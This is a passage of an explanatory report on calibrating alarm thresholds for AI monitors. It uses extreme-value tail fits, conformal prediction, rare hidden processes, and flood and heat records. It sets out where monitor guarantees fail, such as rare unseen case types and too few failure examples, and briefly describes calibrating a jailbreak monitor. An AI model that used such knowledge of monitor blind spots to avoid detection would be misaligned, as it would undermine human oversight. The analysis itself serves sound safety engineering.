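Most alarms don't need a false alarm rate accurate to within 10%. An operator who planned for 1,000 false alarms a day can cope with 1,100, but not with 50,000. In the earlier worked example, the operator had 200 excesses, ξ was 0.2, and the target was 20,000 times rarer than a score above u. By the large-sample formulas, the true false alarm rate in that example would be within a factor of about 60 of the target, in either direction, 95% of the time. With about 640 excesses the factor falls to ten, and with about 7,000 it falls to two. If the excesses are the top 2% of scores, collecting 640 takes 32,000 calibration cases. An operator who estimated the rate by counting, without fitting a tail, would need three million cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one score as rare as the target.

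When no score in a sample exceeds the threshold, counting gives an estimate of zero, or an upper limit from the rule of three. In the simulations in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021), thresholds taken directly from the sample became strongly biased once the expected number of exceedances fell below one. Extrapolation from the top 10% of scores stayed roughly unbiased, even with Hill's estimator.

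An operator may still want more than 95% confidence. Ahn and colleagues point out that a 5% chance of a badly wrong estimate is far larger than a probability of one in a million, and that a cautious user who assumes the worst in those cases would have to put the risk at just over 5%. By their counting formula, raising confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only about four times as many samples.

In *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*, Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022) provide the most direct evidence for extrapolation, using maximum likelihood throughout. In their simplest test, each score was the average of ten draws from a standard normal distribution, and the true probability of exceeding the chosen level was 1.05 in a million. They drew a million scores, estimated the probability by counting the scores above that level and by three generalized Pareto fits, and repeated this 1,000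 times.

| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Fit to the top 1% | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Fit to the top 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| Fit to the top 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Counting gave an estimate of zero in more than 30% of the repetitions, and would have needed 2.8 million scores to match the standard deviation of the fit to the top 0.1%. The fit to the top 1% varied least but was 44% too low on average. More scores would not have corrected this bias, because normal tails approach their limiting shape slowly. The bias is tolerable for an alarm, since a threshold set from this fit to give one false alarm in a million would give about 1.6 in a million.

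None of these methods comes close to the standard that Ahn and colleagues set. Even with the fit to the top 0.1%, the estimates have a standard deviation of 58% of the true value. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Ahn and colleagues' paper is about getting a precise estimate, while the other is about getting a rough one from a sample with about one relevant event.

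Bai and colleagues also averaged draws from Pareto distributions, with true probabilities near one in ten million. With the heaviest tail they tried (ξ = 2/3), the fit to the top 0.1% was as precise as counting with 25 times the data. With ξ = 0.2, the same fit still did well on average, but the fit to the top 1% gave only about a fifth of the true probability.

One of their examples resembles the forecasting problem for AI systems. They trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits, took an image that it classified correctly, and added random noise. The score was the network's highest output for a wrong digit minus its output for the right one, so a score above zero meant a misclassification. With normally distributed noise, pooling all billion noisy images gave a failure rate of about 1.10 per million. Fits to a million images at a time averaged 1.03 per million, and their standard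 deviation was 0.59, compared with 1.04 for estimates made by counting failures. With one type of heavy-tailed noise, the fits averaged 1.33 when the pooled rate was 1.03. Errors of that size would hardly matter to a developer trying to tell whether failures occur once in a million cases or once in a thousand.

Extrapolation failed when Bai and colleagues tried it on a much rarer event. They raised the level in the normal example until the true probability was 1.27 in ten billion. Counting gave an estimate of zero in all 1,000 runs. Half the estimates from the top 0.1% were more than 70 times too low, yet their average was over four times too high because a few were enormous. The successful tests had used events about as rare as one in the whole sample, or ten times rarer, whereas this event was nearly 8,000 times rarer. An operator with 10,000 calibration scores and a target of one in a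 million would be extrapolating 100 times beyond the sample, which falls between the successful tests and this one.

Even an accurate curve can give a threshold that produces too many false alarms on average. If estimates of the threshold scatter evenly around the right value, the low ones add more false alarms than the high ones prevent, because scores are denser lower down. In a simulation with an exact Pareto tail and ξ = 0.3, *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails* (2025) found that scores exceeded the maximum likelihood threshold too often. An average of one score per run exceeded a Bayesian threshold, as intended. The Bayesian method averages over the plausible tails rather than using only the best-fitting one. On distributions whose tails become Pareto only far out, it had to use just the top 0.1% of scores, which made its thresholds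 more variable.

### Rare processes that govern the far tail

In most of these simulations, every score comes from a single process. A real stream may also include scores from a second process that is too rare to appear in the sample, like the security lecturer's files in the earlier example. The harm from this second process depends on how far the operator extrapolates.

Suppose ordinary scores are exponential with mean 1, but one case in 100,000 comes from a second process whose scores are exponential with mean 5. An operator has a sample of only ordinary scores and fits their distribution perfectly. For a target false alarm rate of one in a million, the operator would set the threshold at 13.8. The actual rate would be 1.6 in a million, which is close enough. For a target of one in 100 million, the operator would set the threshold at 18.4, and the actual rate would be 26 times the target,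 because the second process causes most of the false alarms at thresholds above about 14.4.

Panov and Morozova (2021), in *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity*, derived the corresponding limit theorem. Their common process has a Weibull distribution, with a tail index of zero, and their rare process has a power-law tail. If the rare process supplies a fixed share ε of cases, the maximum of a large enough sample follows the heavy-tailed limit, by the classical theorem. If ε instead shrinks as the sample size n grows, and nε, the expected number of rare cases in the sample, stays bounded, the maximum follows the same limit as it would without the rare process. This also holds if nε grows without bound but slowly enough, because the relatively few heavy-tailed scores need not exceed the highest of the many ordinary ones.

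The operator in the example above is in much the same position, because the expected number of rare cases among 10,000 calibration scores is only 0.1. A researcher running a simulation knows about the second process because they programmed it, but the operator has to find out by collecting more cases or by knowing what kinds of case exist. For language models, the obvious counterpart is rare kinds of prompt.

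### Slow runs in program timings

Engineers who design control software for cars need to know how long a program might take in the worst case, since a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. They often time the program thousands of times and extrapolate the tail of the measured times. The running time corresponds to the score, and the acceptable probability of an overrun to q. *Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation* (Manau, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a small share of runs are slow for a different reason from the rest, such as a change in the system's operating mode.

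The first example is a simulation in which 99% of running times are normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and 1% are normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 3. The true tail index is zero. A standard automatic procedure placed the threshold u below the slow runs, so the gap between the two groups made the tail look heavy. At low probabilities, the generalized Pareto fit put the bound at more than three times its true value. An exponential fit above the same threshold put it too low. A monitor using the first bound would miss failures, and one using the second would raise too many false alarms.

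The sample had passed the usual checks. Engineers normally use the KPSS test to check whether timings all come from the same distribution. It looks for drift over time in the series as a whole, so slow runs that make up 1% of the series barely affect the result. Manau and colleagues argue that a test strict enough to detect them would reject practically every sample. Another check, the extremogram, measures how often one extreme value follows another, so it can miss scattered slow runs.

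A more basic reason is that if every run has the same independent 1% chance of being slow, the running times do all come from one distribution, the mixture, so a test that passes them is correct. The fit fails because u is below the point where slow runs begin to dominate the tail, and the tail settles into its limiting shape only above that point.

Manau and colleagues propose an algorithm, TailID, that looks for such a point. It sets aside roughly the highest 5% of the scores in the tail and estimates ξ from the rest, with a 99.99% confidence interval. It then returns the highest scores one at a time, lowest first, recalculating both each time. If a score moves the estimate of ξ outside the previous interval, TailID flags that score and every higher one as a possible second process. If it flags more than 40 scores, the engineer refits the tail from the lowest of them. If it flags fewer,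 the engineer needs more runs, and if those aren't available, Manau and colleagues advise against extrapolating. In a simulated mixture of two exponential distributions, where the true ξ was zero, the ordinary procedure estimated 0.55 and TailID estimated 0.006.

They then timed real programs on an Nvidia computer built for cars. They assembled 2,790 random workloads from operations common in AI software, such as matrix multiplication, and only 39 passed all the existing tests. TailID flagged no scores in five of the 39 (12.8%), 1 to 40 scores in nine (23.1%), and more than 40 in the other 25 (64.1%).

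The finding that 34 of 39 approved samples have a mixed tail probably overstates the problem. TailID's confidence interval uses a standard error of ξ/√N, where N is the number of scores in the tail. That is right if the scale is known, but TailID estimates the scale too, which raises the standard error to (1 + ξ)/√N. At ξ = 0.2 the interval is six times too narrow, and its width shrinks to zero as ξ does, so the algorithm may flag ordinary scores in light tails. The mixed tail also had little practical effect in the one real workload for which the paper gives figures. For the running time that one run in 10,000 exceeds, the generalized Pareto estimate was 0.68% too high before the correction and 0.04% too high after it. The simulated examples are better evidence that a mixture can seriously distort estimates, because their true tail is known well beyond the sample.

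TailID can flag only slow runs that the sample contains. If a slow mode occurs once in 100,000 runs and the engineer times 10,000, there is usually nothing to flag, and the tail passes the check. Some engineers avoid fitting a tail and instead use inequalities that bound the probability of a long run in terms of an average, such as the mean or the mean square. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025) note in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* that this removes the need to decide where the tail begins, though the bounds can be very pessimistic for heavy tails. The engineer still has to estimate the averages from the measured runs, so the bound doesn't account for a mode that never appeared in them.

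## What conformal prediction guarantees beyond the calibration sample

Every extrapolation so far assumes that a fitted curve still holds where there are no scores to check it. Conformal prediction instead sets a threshold by counting places in a ranking of the calibration scores, and its guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and any number of calibration cases. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s, and split conformal prediction, the version now in common use, dates from 2002.

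### The recipe and the ranking argument

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts with a classifier that gives each possible label for an image a probability. The score of a label is one minus its probability, so a high score means a poor fit. The method scores the correct labels of about 500 images, finds a level that roughly 90% of those scores stay below, and then lists, for each new image, every label whose score is no higher than that level. The list contains the correct label at least 90% of the time even if the classifier is bad, although a bad classifier makes the lists long.

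An alarm needs only a single yes or no for each case, so the recipe is shorter:

1. Fix the monitor, without using the calibration data.
2. Score n harmless cases.
3. Choose an error rate α, which for an alarm is the false alarm rate q, and calculate k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Use the kth lowest calibration score as the threshold, and raise an alarm for any new case that scores above it.

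With n = 999 and α = 0.01, k is 990. Barring ties, exchangeability makes a new harmless case equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its score exceeds the 990th calibration score only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has probability 10/1,000, or 1%.

In general the probability is 1 − k/(n + 1), which is at most α and less than 1/(n + 1) below it. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, the quality of the monitor, or n being large.

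The conformal guarantee requires the monitor to treat calibration cases and new cases alike. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise in which a researcher has two models and keeps the one with smaller errors on the calibration data. That choice alone voids the guarantee. An operator who adjusts a monitor until the calibration cases stop setting it off has the same problem, and needs a fresh set of harmless cases to set the threshold.

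The operator also has to decide what counts as a case. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which sets alarms for a two-armed robot, notes that successive readings tend to be correlated and are therefore not exchangeable. Its detector keeps only the highest score from each run, so the ranking compares whole runs. For a chat service, the equivalent unit might be a conversation, or everything one user does in a day.

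### Where the ranking runs out

With the same 999 cases and α = 0.0001, k is 999.9 rounded up, or 1,000. There is no 1,000th score, so the threshold is infinite by convention, and the monitor meets the guarantee by never raising an alarm. This happens whenever α is below 1/(n + 1).

Some real monitors operate at this limit. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes alarms calibrated on 19 successful runs of each task, with α = 0.05. Here k = 19, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the runs. With 18 runs, there would have been no finite threshold at 5%.

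A cleverer rule can't get around the limit without an assumption about the distribution. For any rule that always turns 999 harmless scores into a finite threshold, some distribution makes the average false alarm rate exceed a target of one in 10,000. Suppose one harmless case in 1,000 is of an odd kind. A sample of 999 has a 37% chance of containing no odd cases, and then the threshold can't depend on how high odd cases score. If they score high enough, practically all of them will exceed the threshold. The false alarm rate therefore averages at least about 37% of one in 1,000, or 3.7 in 10,000.

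### An average over calibration sets

The 1% in the first example is an average over all the sets of 999 cases the operator might have collected. The operator has only one of those sets, and the threshold calculated from it has a fixed false alarm rate that could be higher or lower than 1%.

According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the true false alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters α(n + 1) and (1 − α)(n + 1) if the cases are independent, the scores have no ties and α(n + 1) is a whole number. This is because replacing each score with the share of harmless cases that score below it keeps the ranking the same and turns the scores into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The kth lowest of n such numbers has a beta distribution.

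With n = 9,999 and α = 0.0001, the threshold is the highest calibration score. By the rule of three, about one calibration set in twenty then gives a false alarm rate more than three times the target. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls such an unlucky draw a "bad calibration event" and notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the beta distribution.

More calibration cases reduce the spread. For a target of one in 10,000:

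| Calibration cases | Threshold | Rate that one calibration set in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | Highest score | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| 99,999 | 10th highest | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| 999,999 | 100th highest | 1.2 in 10,000 |

An operator needs about 30,000 cases, three times as many as the average guarantee requires, to be 95% confident that the actual false alarm rate is below one in 10,000. If the surgical robot's runs are independent, its 19 calibration runs leave a 4.6% chance that the actual rate is above 15%.

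The beta distribution applies only to independent cases. If cases are exchangeable but not independent, each new case still has an error probability of at most α, but the errors may occur together. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compares a single driver with a company that runs a large fleet. Most drivers will never face more than one imminent collision, so correlated errors in the warning system matter little to them. A company has to worry about many cars failing to warn at once, and the developer of a widely used AI model is in the same position.

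The guarantee also holds only on average across kinds of case. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which group A makes up 90% and group B 10%. A method that is always right for A and always wrong for B is still right 90% of the time overall, which meets a 90% target. Similarly, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate could flag every request from the 1% of users who are security researchers. The operator can prevent this by calibrating each group separately, but then the 1/(n + 1) limit applies to each group's own sample. A group with 200 calibration cases can't have a guaranteed false alarm rate below about one in 200 unless the monitor never flags anyone in it.

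### Which cases the operator has to collect

Calibrating on harmless cases limits the false alarm rate, but the share of failures caught depends on the quality of the score. Angelopoulos and Bates set a threshold for toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages using only non-toxic comments, with a false alarm limit of α = 10%. The filter caught 70% of the toxic comments. The ranking argument guarantees only the 10% limit, since the 70% was measured on known toxic comments.

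In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested language models as phishing and spam filters. They set each conformal threshold from 2,000 legitimate emails to target a 1% false alarm rate, and compared it with an ordinary threshold chosen on a separate validation set. BERT, a small language model, had been trained on this kind of email, while the two larger models had only a prompt.

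| Monitor | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false alarms, share caught | Conformal threshold: false alarms, share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds met the target, but GPT-4o's threshold missed more than two in five of the unwanted emails. GPT-4o produced only ten distinct scores, which left few places to put a threshold, and the one that satisfied the guarantee was far stricter than necessary. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on each email with some randomness and averaged the results, it produced 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2% of the unwanted emails with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

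The comparison probably overstates the conformal method's advantage. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails. About 68 of them would have set off the Claude monitor at a true false alarm rate of 4%, compared with about 17 at the intended 1%, so bad luck in the sample can't explain the overshoot. The ordinary method more likely overshot because it flagged emails that tied with its threshold, in which case handling ties more carefully would have removed much of the difference. Bista and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover the share of phishing caught.

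To bound missed failures, the operator uses the same method with the roles reversed, ranking a new failure among known failures. Luo and colleagues did this for a system that warns drivers when another car is about to come too close. A trajectory model predicts where the surrounding cars will go, and the predicted distance to the nearest one is the score. The researchers prove that a system calibrated on M situations that became unsafe misses at most a share ε + 1/(M + 1) of such situations, where the designer chooses ε. A 5% limit therefore requires at least 20 unsafe examples, and they found that about 30 were enough to keep false alarms low in practice.

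Thirty examples can be enough for the conformal limit, even though the rule of three puts an upper limit of 10% on misses after 30 catches, because the conformal limit is an average over many possible sets of 30. A threshold that only just catches all 30 misses one failure in 31 on average, or 3.2%, though a single unlucky set can do much worse.

With too few examples of failures, the system has to raise an alarm every time. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system uses only the ordering of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε from T unsafe examples, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. With 30 examples and a miss rate limit of 1%, it must flag at least 69% of safe situations. With no examples, a system guaranteed to catch 95% of failures must also flag at least 95% of safe situations, so raising alarms at random 95% of the time would do just as well.

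The same requirement holds for language models. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) bound the share of successful jailbreaks, conversations where a user gets a model to produce content it should refuse. To do so, they calibrate on malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the jailbreak occurs. They note that harmless conversations are typically easier to obtain, and suggest hiring randomly chosen teams of testers to produce the malicious ones. That works for attacks that testers can carry out on request, but T is zero for a failure that no one has ever produced.

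### Adding a fitted tail

Harmless cases are easier to collect, but an operator with 10,000 of them still can't get a finite threshold at one in a million by ranking alone. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) replaces the missing score with an extrapolated one. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest calibration scores and uses the threshold formula to calculate a threshold above them.

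Using the fitted level directly would ignore the error in the fit. In the earlier simulations, setting the threshold too low added more errors than setting it too high by the same amount removed. Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the level, and they prove how wide the interval has to be.

Let s be the level that a new score exceeds with probability α₁, and let U be the upper end of an interval that contains s with probability at least 1 − α₂. A new score is certain to stay at or below U if it is no higher than s and U is no lower than s. The new case is independent of the calibration data, so the two probabilities multiply:

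P(new score ≤ U) ≥ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂).

The error rate is therefore at most α if the right-hand side is at least 1 − α, which holds when α₁ and α₂ are both set to about α/2. For α = 0.00001, the operator estimates the level that one case in 200,000 exceeds, and takes the upper end of a 99.9995% confidence interval for that level.

Ahn and colleagues object that a 5% chance of a bad estimate is far larger than the probability being estimated. Using the extreme confidence level answers this objection, but the proposition holds only if the interval contains the true level as often as it should. An interval from a fitted tail does so only approximately, even when the fitted family is right, and the approximation is least reliable at such high confidence. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, and say this is unavoidable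 when extrapolating.

It can also make the monitor miss many failures. In the earlier worked example, with 200 excesses, ξ = 0.2 and a target of one in a million, the plain fit puts the threshold about 31 above u. A profile-likelihood interval at the confidence that the proposition requires typically has its upper end several thousand above u. A monitor that used this upper end as its threshold would hardly ever raise an alarm, whether false or correct.

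### Simulated tests of the combined method

In their simulations, Pasche and colleagues predict an upper limit for a quantity that depends on ten other variables. A model forecasts a high quantile of the quantity, and the score is the amount by which the actual value exceeds the forecast. The calibration step adds a correction to the forecast to give the upper limit, and an error is a value above that limit.

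The calibration sets contained 1,000, about 3,160 or 10,000 cases, and α ranged from 0.001 down to 0.00001. The tail fit always used the top 5% of scores, so the smallest sets supplied 50 excesses. Pasche and colleagues ran each combination 100 times, with both heavy-tailed and normal noise. They also varied the forecasts, using the true quantiles, a neural network trained on 5,000 cases, and a deliberately unsuitable linear model.

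Ordinary conformal prediction gave an infinite limit in nine of the fifteen combinations of sample size and α. The plain generalized Pareto fit always gave a finite limit, but its error rate was too high when the noise was heavy-tailed, the calibration set was small and α was very low.

Three ways of calculating the confidence interval did better. The profile-likelihood interval was the most cautious, and its average error rate met the target in every combination when the true quantiles were used as forecasts. The bootstrap, which refits the tail to many random resamples of the scores, slightly missed the target at the lowest values of α, as did a symmetric interval based on the standard error. With normal noise, all three gave limits higher than necessary.

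The profile-likelihood method also failed to produce a number in up to 85% of runs in the hardest case, with 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.00001. Far above the estimate, the likelihood becomes almost flat, so the software can't find the point where it has fallen far enough. The failure rate dropped to at most 2% with about 3,160 cases and to zero with 10,000. Pasche and colleagues found that a small change to u often solves the problem, and they recommend switching to the bootstrap when it doesn't. In the hardest case, an operator may therefore often get an interval that is slightly too short.

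That case is 100 times rarer than the ranking limit. The same ratio applies to an operator with 10,000 scores and a target of one in a million, who would have more excesses to fit but would need an even higher confidence level.

With the neural network's forecasts, the profile-likelihood method fell slightly short in one combination, α = 0.00001 with 10,000 calibration cases, the largest sample. This is probably because a tail fitted to the top 5% of scores is slightly wrong regardless of sample size, while the interval around it narrows as the sample grows. With fewer cases, the interval was wide enough to compensate for the error.

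### Thirty-eight years on the Aare

Pasche and colleagues then tried the method on the river Aare, which has caused several major floods in Bern. They set an upper limit for the next day's average flow, using the previous ten days of rainfall at six weather stations and flow at an upstream gauge. They trained several forecasting models on data from before 1951, calibrated the limits on the next ten years, and tested them on the 38 years after that. Because river flow is seasonal, the days are not exchangeable, so they gave more weight to calibration days from the same time of year as the day being forecast.

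At the strictest setting, α = 0.0001, the river should have exceeded a correct method's limit on about 1.4 days in the 38 years. Ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite limits at this setting and the next strictest. The river exceeded its finite limits at moderately strict settings more often than it exceeded the uncorrected forecasts. The extended method gave finite limits at every setting, and for every forecasting model the river exceeded them less often than the target allowed. On 25 July 1973, for example, the flow was above the neural network's uncorrected limit but below the corrected one.

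This is weak evidence at the strictest setting. Fewer than 1.4 exceedances means one or none, and if the days were independent, a method with twice the intended error rate would still have a 23% chance of producing so few. The less strict settings provide a better test because they involve many more exceedances, but they require less extrapolation.

The result also depends somewhat on which years supply the calibration data. When Pasche and colleagues varied the calibration period from 3 to 15 years, adding years sometimes made the limits less reliable. They suggest this happened because the largest flows came in years 1, 3 and 15, so the years in between added mostly ordinary days and made the tail look lighter. In a few combinations the river exceeded the limits too often, though less badly than with ordinary conformal prediction or no correction.

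The Aare is an easier problem than an AI monitor in one way, because the gauge measures the dangerous quantity itself every day. A threshold that the river rarely exceeds therefore also limits unexpected floods. A monitor's score on harmless requests is only an indirect sign of danger, so the same calculation limits false alarms instead.

The test also stopped in 1999, although the record continues. Pasche and colleagues left out the later years because of what they describe as a major distribution shift. Leaving them out is reasonable when testing a method that assumes past and future days are alike, apart from the seasons. But someone setting a flood limit in 1999 would have had to use it in those later years.

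## What flood and heat records show about extrapolation

Flood engineers routinely set design levels far above any flood in their records. Most of those levels will go untested for centuries, but in the summer of 2021 a flood in Germany and a heatwave in North America tested extrapolations from about seventy years of data.

### From a record to a design level

A design level is the return level that a dike, bridge or dam has to withstand. Hydrologists usually estimate it in one of two ways. With annual maxima, they keep the highest flow of each year and fit the limiting distribution for maxima, the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV), which has a location μ and a scale σ as well as the tail index ξ. The level that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T is

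z_T = μ + (σ/ξ)·[(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1].

With peaks over threshold, they keep the peak of every separate flood above u. If there are λ of these a year on average, the level is

z_T = u + (σ/ξ)·[(λT)^ξ − 1].

This is the threshold formula for alarms, with λT in place of N_u/(nq). A river with three floods a year above u supplies 150 excesses in fifty years, and λT for its 10,000-year level is 30,000. The operator in the earlier worked example extrapolated about as far, with 200 excesses and a ratio of 20,000.

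Using annual maxima discards more of the data, but the hydrologist doesn't have to choose the threshold u or decide which peaks belong to the same storm. With either method, a 100-year level is less remote than its name suggests, because a river has a 26% chance of exceeding it at least once in 30 years.

### The Dutch dikes

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people there. At Hoek van Holland, near Rotterdam, the water reached 3.85 m above the national reference level. The previous record, set in 1894, was 3.28 m. Dike builders had often used the highest recorded level as their guide.

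That summer, the government's Delta Committee asked the Mathematisch Centrum, a research institute in Amsterdam, to study how often such levels occur. As part of this work, van Dantzig and Hemelrijk's *Extrapolatie van de frequentielijn der hoge waterstanden te Hoek van Holland* (1958) extrapolated the frequency of high water from selected storms. The committee also weighed the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent. For central Holland, the area with the most people and property, its standard was a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. The readings covered about seventy years, so this standard required extrapolating to a level expected once in a period some 140 times as long as the record.

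*Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* describes the standards that followed, which ranged from one in 250 to one in 10,000 a year. Each was the yearly probability of the water levels and waves that a dike had to withstand safely. The government introduced new standards in 2014, and they became law in 2017. They limit the probability that a stretch of dike fails, whatever the cause. Nobody behind a dike should have more than a one in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood, and the limits are stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great damage.

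The change matters because a dike can fail when the water is well below the design level, for instance when water seeps underneath it. The old standards limited only how often the water exceeded a level, just as an alarm threshold set on harmless cases limits only how often harmless cases exceed it.

### A different curve in the United States

US federal agencies fit a different family of curves. A federal committee recommended the log-Pearson Type III distribution in 1967, according to the Hydrology Subcommittee's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*. The current edition, Bulletin 17C (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), keeps that distribution and encourages state, local and private organisations to use the same method, so that everyone involved in federal planning works from comparable estimates.

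The method assumes that the logarithms of the annual peaks follow a Pearson Type III distribution, which is a shifted and possibly reversed gamma distribution. Limit theorems for maxima don't imply this choice, but the resulting distribution of flows can have any of the three types of tail those theorems allow. If the natural logarithms have standard deviation s and positive skew g, the tail is close to a power law with ξ = sg/2. With no skew, the flows are lognormal and ξ is 0. With negative skew, the flows have an upper limit.

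The larger difference is which data determine the tail. Peaks over threshold uses only the highest values, whereas a log-Pearson fit takes the skew from all the annual peaks, so a few very dry years can change the estimate of a 1,000-year flood. Bulletin 17C includes a procedure for low floods that have too much influence. HFAWG's *Bulletin 17C*, the web page of the group behind the revision, explains that the guideline uses a weighted skew because skew is hard to estimate from a short record. The weighting combines the station's own skew with a regional value. The fitting method can also use floods known only within a range, and ASFPM's *USGS Publishes Bulletin 17C* lists historical, geological and botanical evidence among the sources.

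### The Ahr flood of July 2021

In July 2021, the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine, flooded, killing 134 people in the valley and destroying the gauge at Altenahr before the water peaked. A reconstruction from high-water marks puts the peak there at 1,000 to 1,200 cubic metres per second (m³/s). According to the local yearbook Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler's *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (2023), the official 100-year discharge at the time was 241 m³/s. The gauge had never measured more than 236 m³/s.

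The continuous record begins in 1946, but people in the valley had marked earlier floods on their houses. In 2014, the geographers Roggenkamp and Herget used such marks to estimate the peaks of five floods between 1804 and 1920. Their figures imply about 500 m³/s at Altenahr in 1910 and 1,090 in 1804, though the 1804 peak could have been anywhere from 850 to 1,440. The official hazard assessment left these floods out.

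In *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) compared a GEV fit to the 74 gauged years with one that adds the five historical floods. They filled the missing years by drawing at random from smaller recorded floods. They also started the record some years before 1804, because a record that opens with its largest flood makes such floods look too common. Neither fit includes the 2021 flood, which they assumed was as large as the one in 1804.

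| | Gauge record, 1946–2019 | With historical floods (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index ξ | 0.06 | 0.26 (about 0.1 to 0.4) |
| 100-year discharge, m³/s | 227 | 315 (269 to 365) |
| 1,000-year discharge, m³/s | 322 | 609 (465 to 795) |
| Return period of the 2021 flood, years | More than 100 million | 8,663 (2,645 to 58,731) |

These discharges imply that μ is about 70 m³/s and σ just under 30 in both fits, so nearly all the difference comes from ξ. The first curve fitted the gauged floods very well, but the gauge record was weak evidence for such a light tail. With 74 annual maxima, the usual large-sample formula gives an uncertainty in ξ of about 0.17 in either direction. If ξ were at the upper end of that range, the flood's return period would have been tens of thousands of years.

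Including the historical floods raised the 100-year estimate by 39%, but even a wall built to the new 1,000-year level would have been far too low. The floods of 1804 and 1910 both lie outside the second fit's 90% interval, even though the fit includes them. Its central estimate puts the chance of another flood as large as the one in 1804 within the following 217 years at only 2.5%.

Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the record mixes two kinds of flood. Most annual maxima came in winter, but the largest floods, including those of 1804, 1910, 2016 and 2021, came in summer. This may be a real example of the hidden mixtures simulated earlier. If it is, extreme floods could be much more likely than either fit implies.

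They therefore recommend that hazard maps show the largest reliably documented flood as well as the statistical levels. The official map for extreme floods, which used 1.26 times the 100-year discharge, showed relatively little danger to built-up areas in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 69 of the dead had lived. A simulation of the 1804 flood came much closer to matching the area flooded in 2021 but fell slightly short, partly because debris had blocked the bridges that year.

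Geological evidence reaches further back. The abstract *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr river reveal recurring high magnitude flood events* describes sediments from the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021, and from an unknown flood around the sixth century. Scientific Frontline's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026) dates the unknown flood to about the end of the fifth century. Christoph Zielhofer, who led the study, concludes that violent floods at intervals of centuries to millennia are normal in the valley.

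A new AI model has no history comparable to flood and heat records. Its developer may have logs from earlier models, but extrapolating from them means assuming that the old and new models produce extreme scores by the same process.

### Temperatures above the upper limit

*Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) studied the June 2021 heatwave using the temperature of the hottest day each year, averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The record up to 2020 was 34.0 °C, and in 2021 the temperature reached 39.7 °C.

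A GEV distribution fitted to the earlier years, with a location μ that rises with global temperature, described those years very well. But ξ was about −0.4, so the distribution had an upper limit, μ − σ/ξ, which was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C for the climate of 2021. The heatwave was 4.2 °C above that limit. *Explaining the unexplainable (2023)* notes that another study had found the same problem.

Philip and colleagues then tried two other fits. In one, they still left out the 2021 value but rejected every curve that made it impossible. This raised ξ to about −0.2, fit the earlier years noticeably worse, and gave a return period of at least 10,000 years. In the other, they included 2021 as an ordinary data point and got a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100 years. They found none of the three fits fully satisfying and used the last one. Leaving out the event that prompted a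 study can make such events look too rare, while including it can make them look too common.

A 1,000-year heatwave is also less surprising if one counts all the places it could have happened. The hot area covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so there are some sixty areas of that size, and one of them should have such a heatwave roughly every 15 years, though the 1,000-year figure is uncertain. Similarly, a company with sixty independent monitors should expect a 1,000-year score on one of them about as often.

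Including a trend helps, but it didn't prevent this failure, since the fit with the limit of 35.5 °C already had one. In the fit that includes 2021, the hottest days are 3.1 °C hotter than they would have been in the late nineteenth century (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8 °C), a change that a fit assuming a constant climate would miss. Philip and colleagues say the heatwave may have been very bad luck, or that feedbacks may have amplified it in a way not seen in earlier heatwaves.

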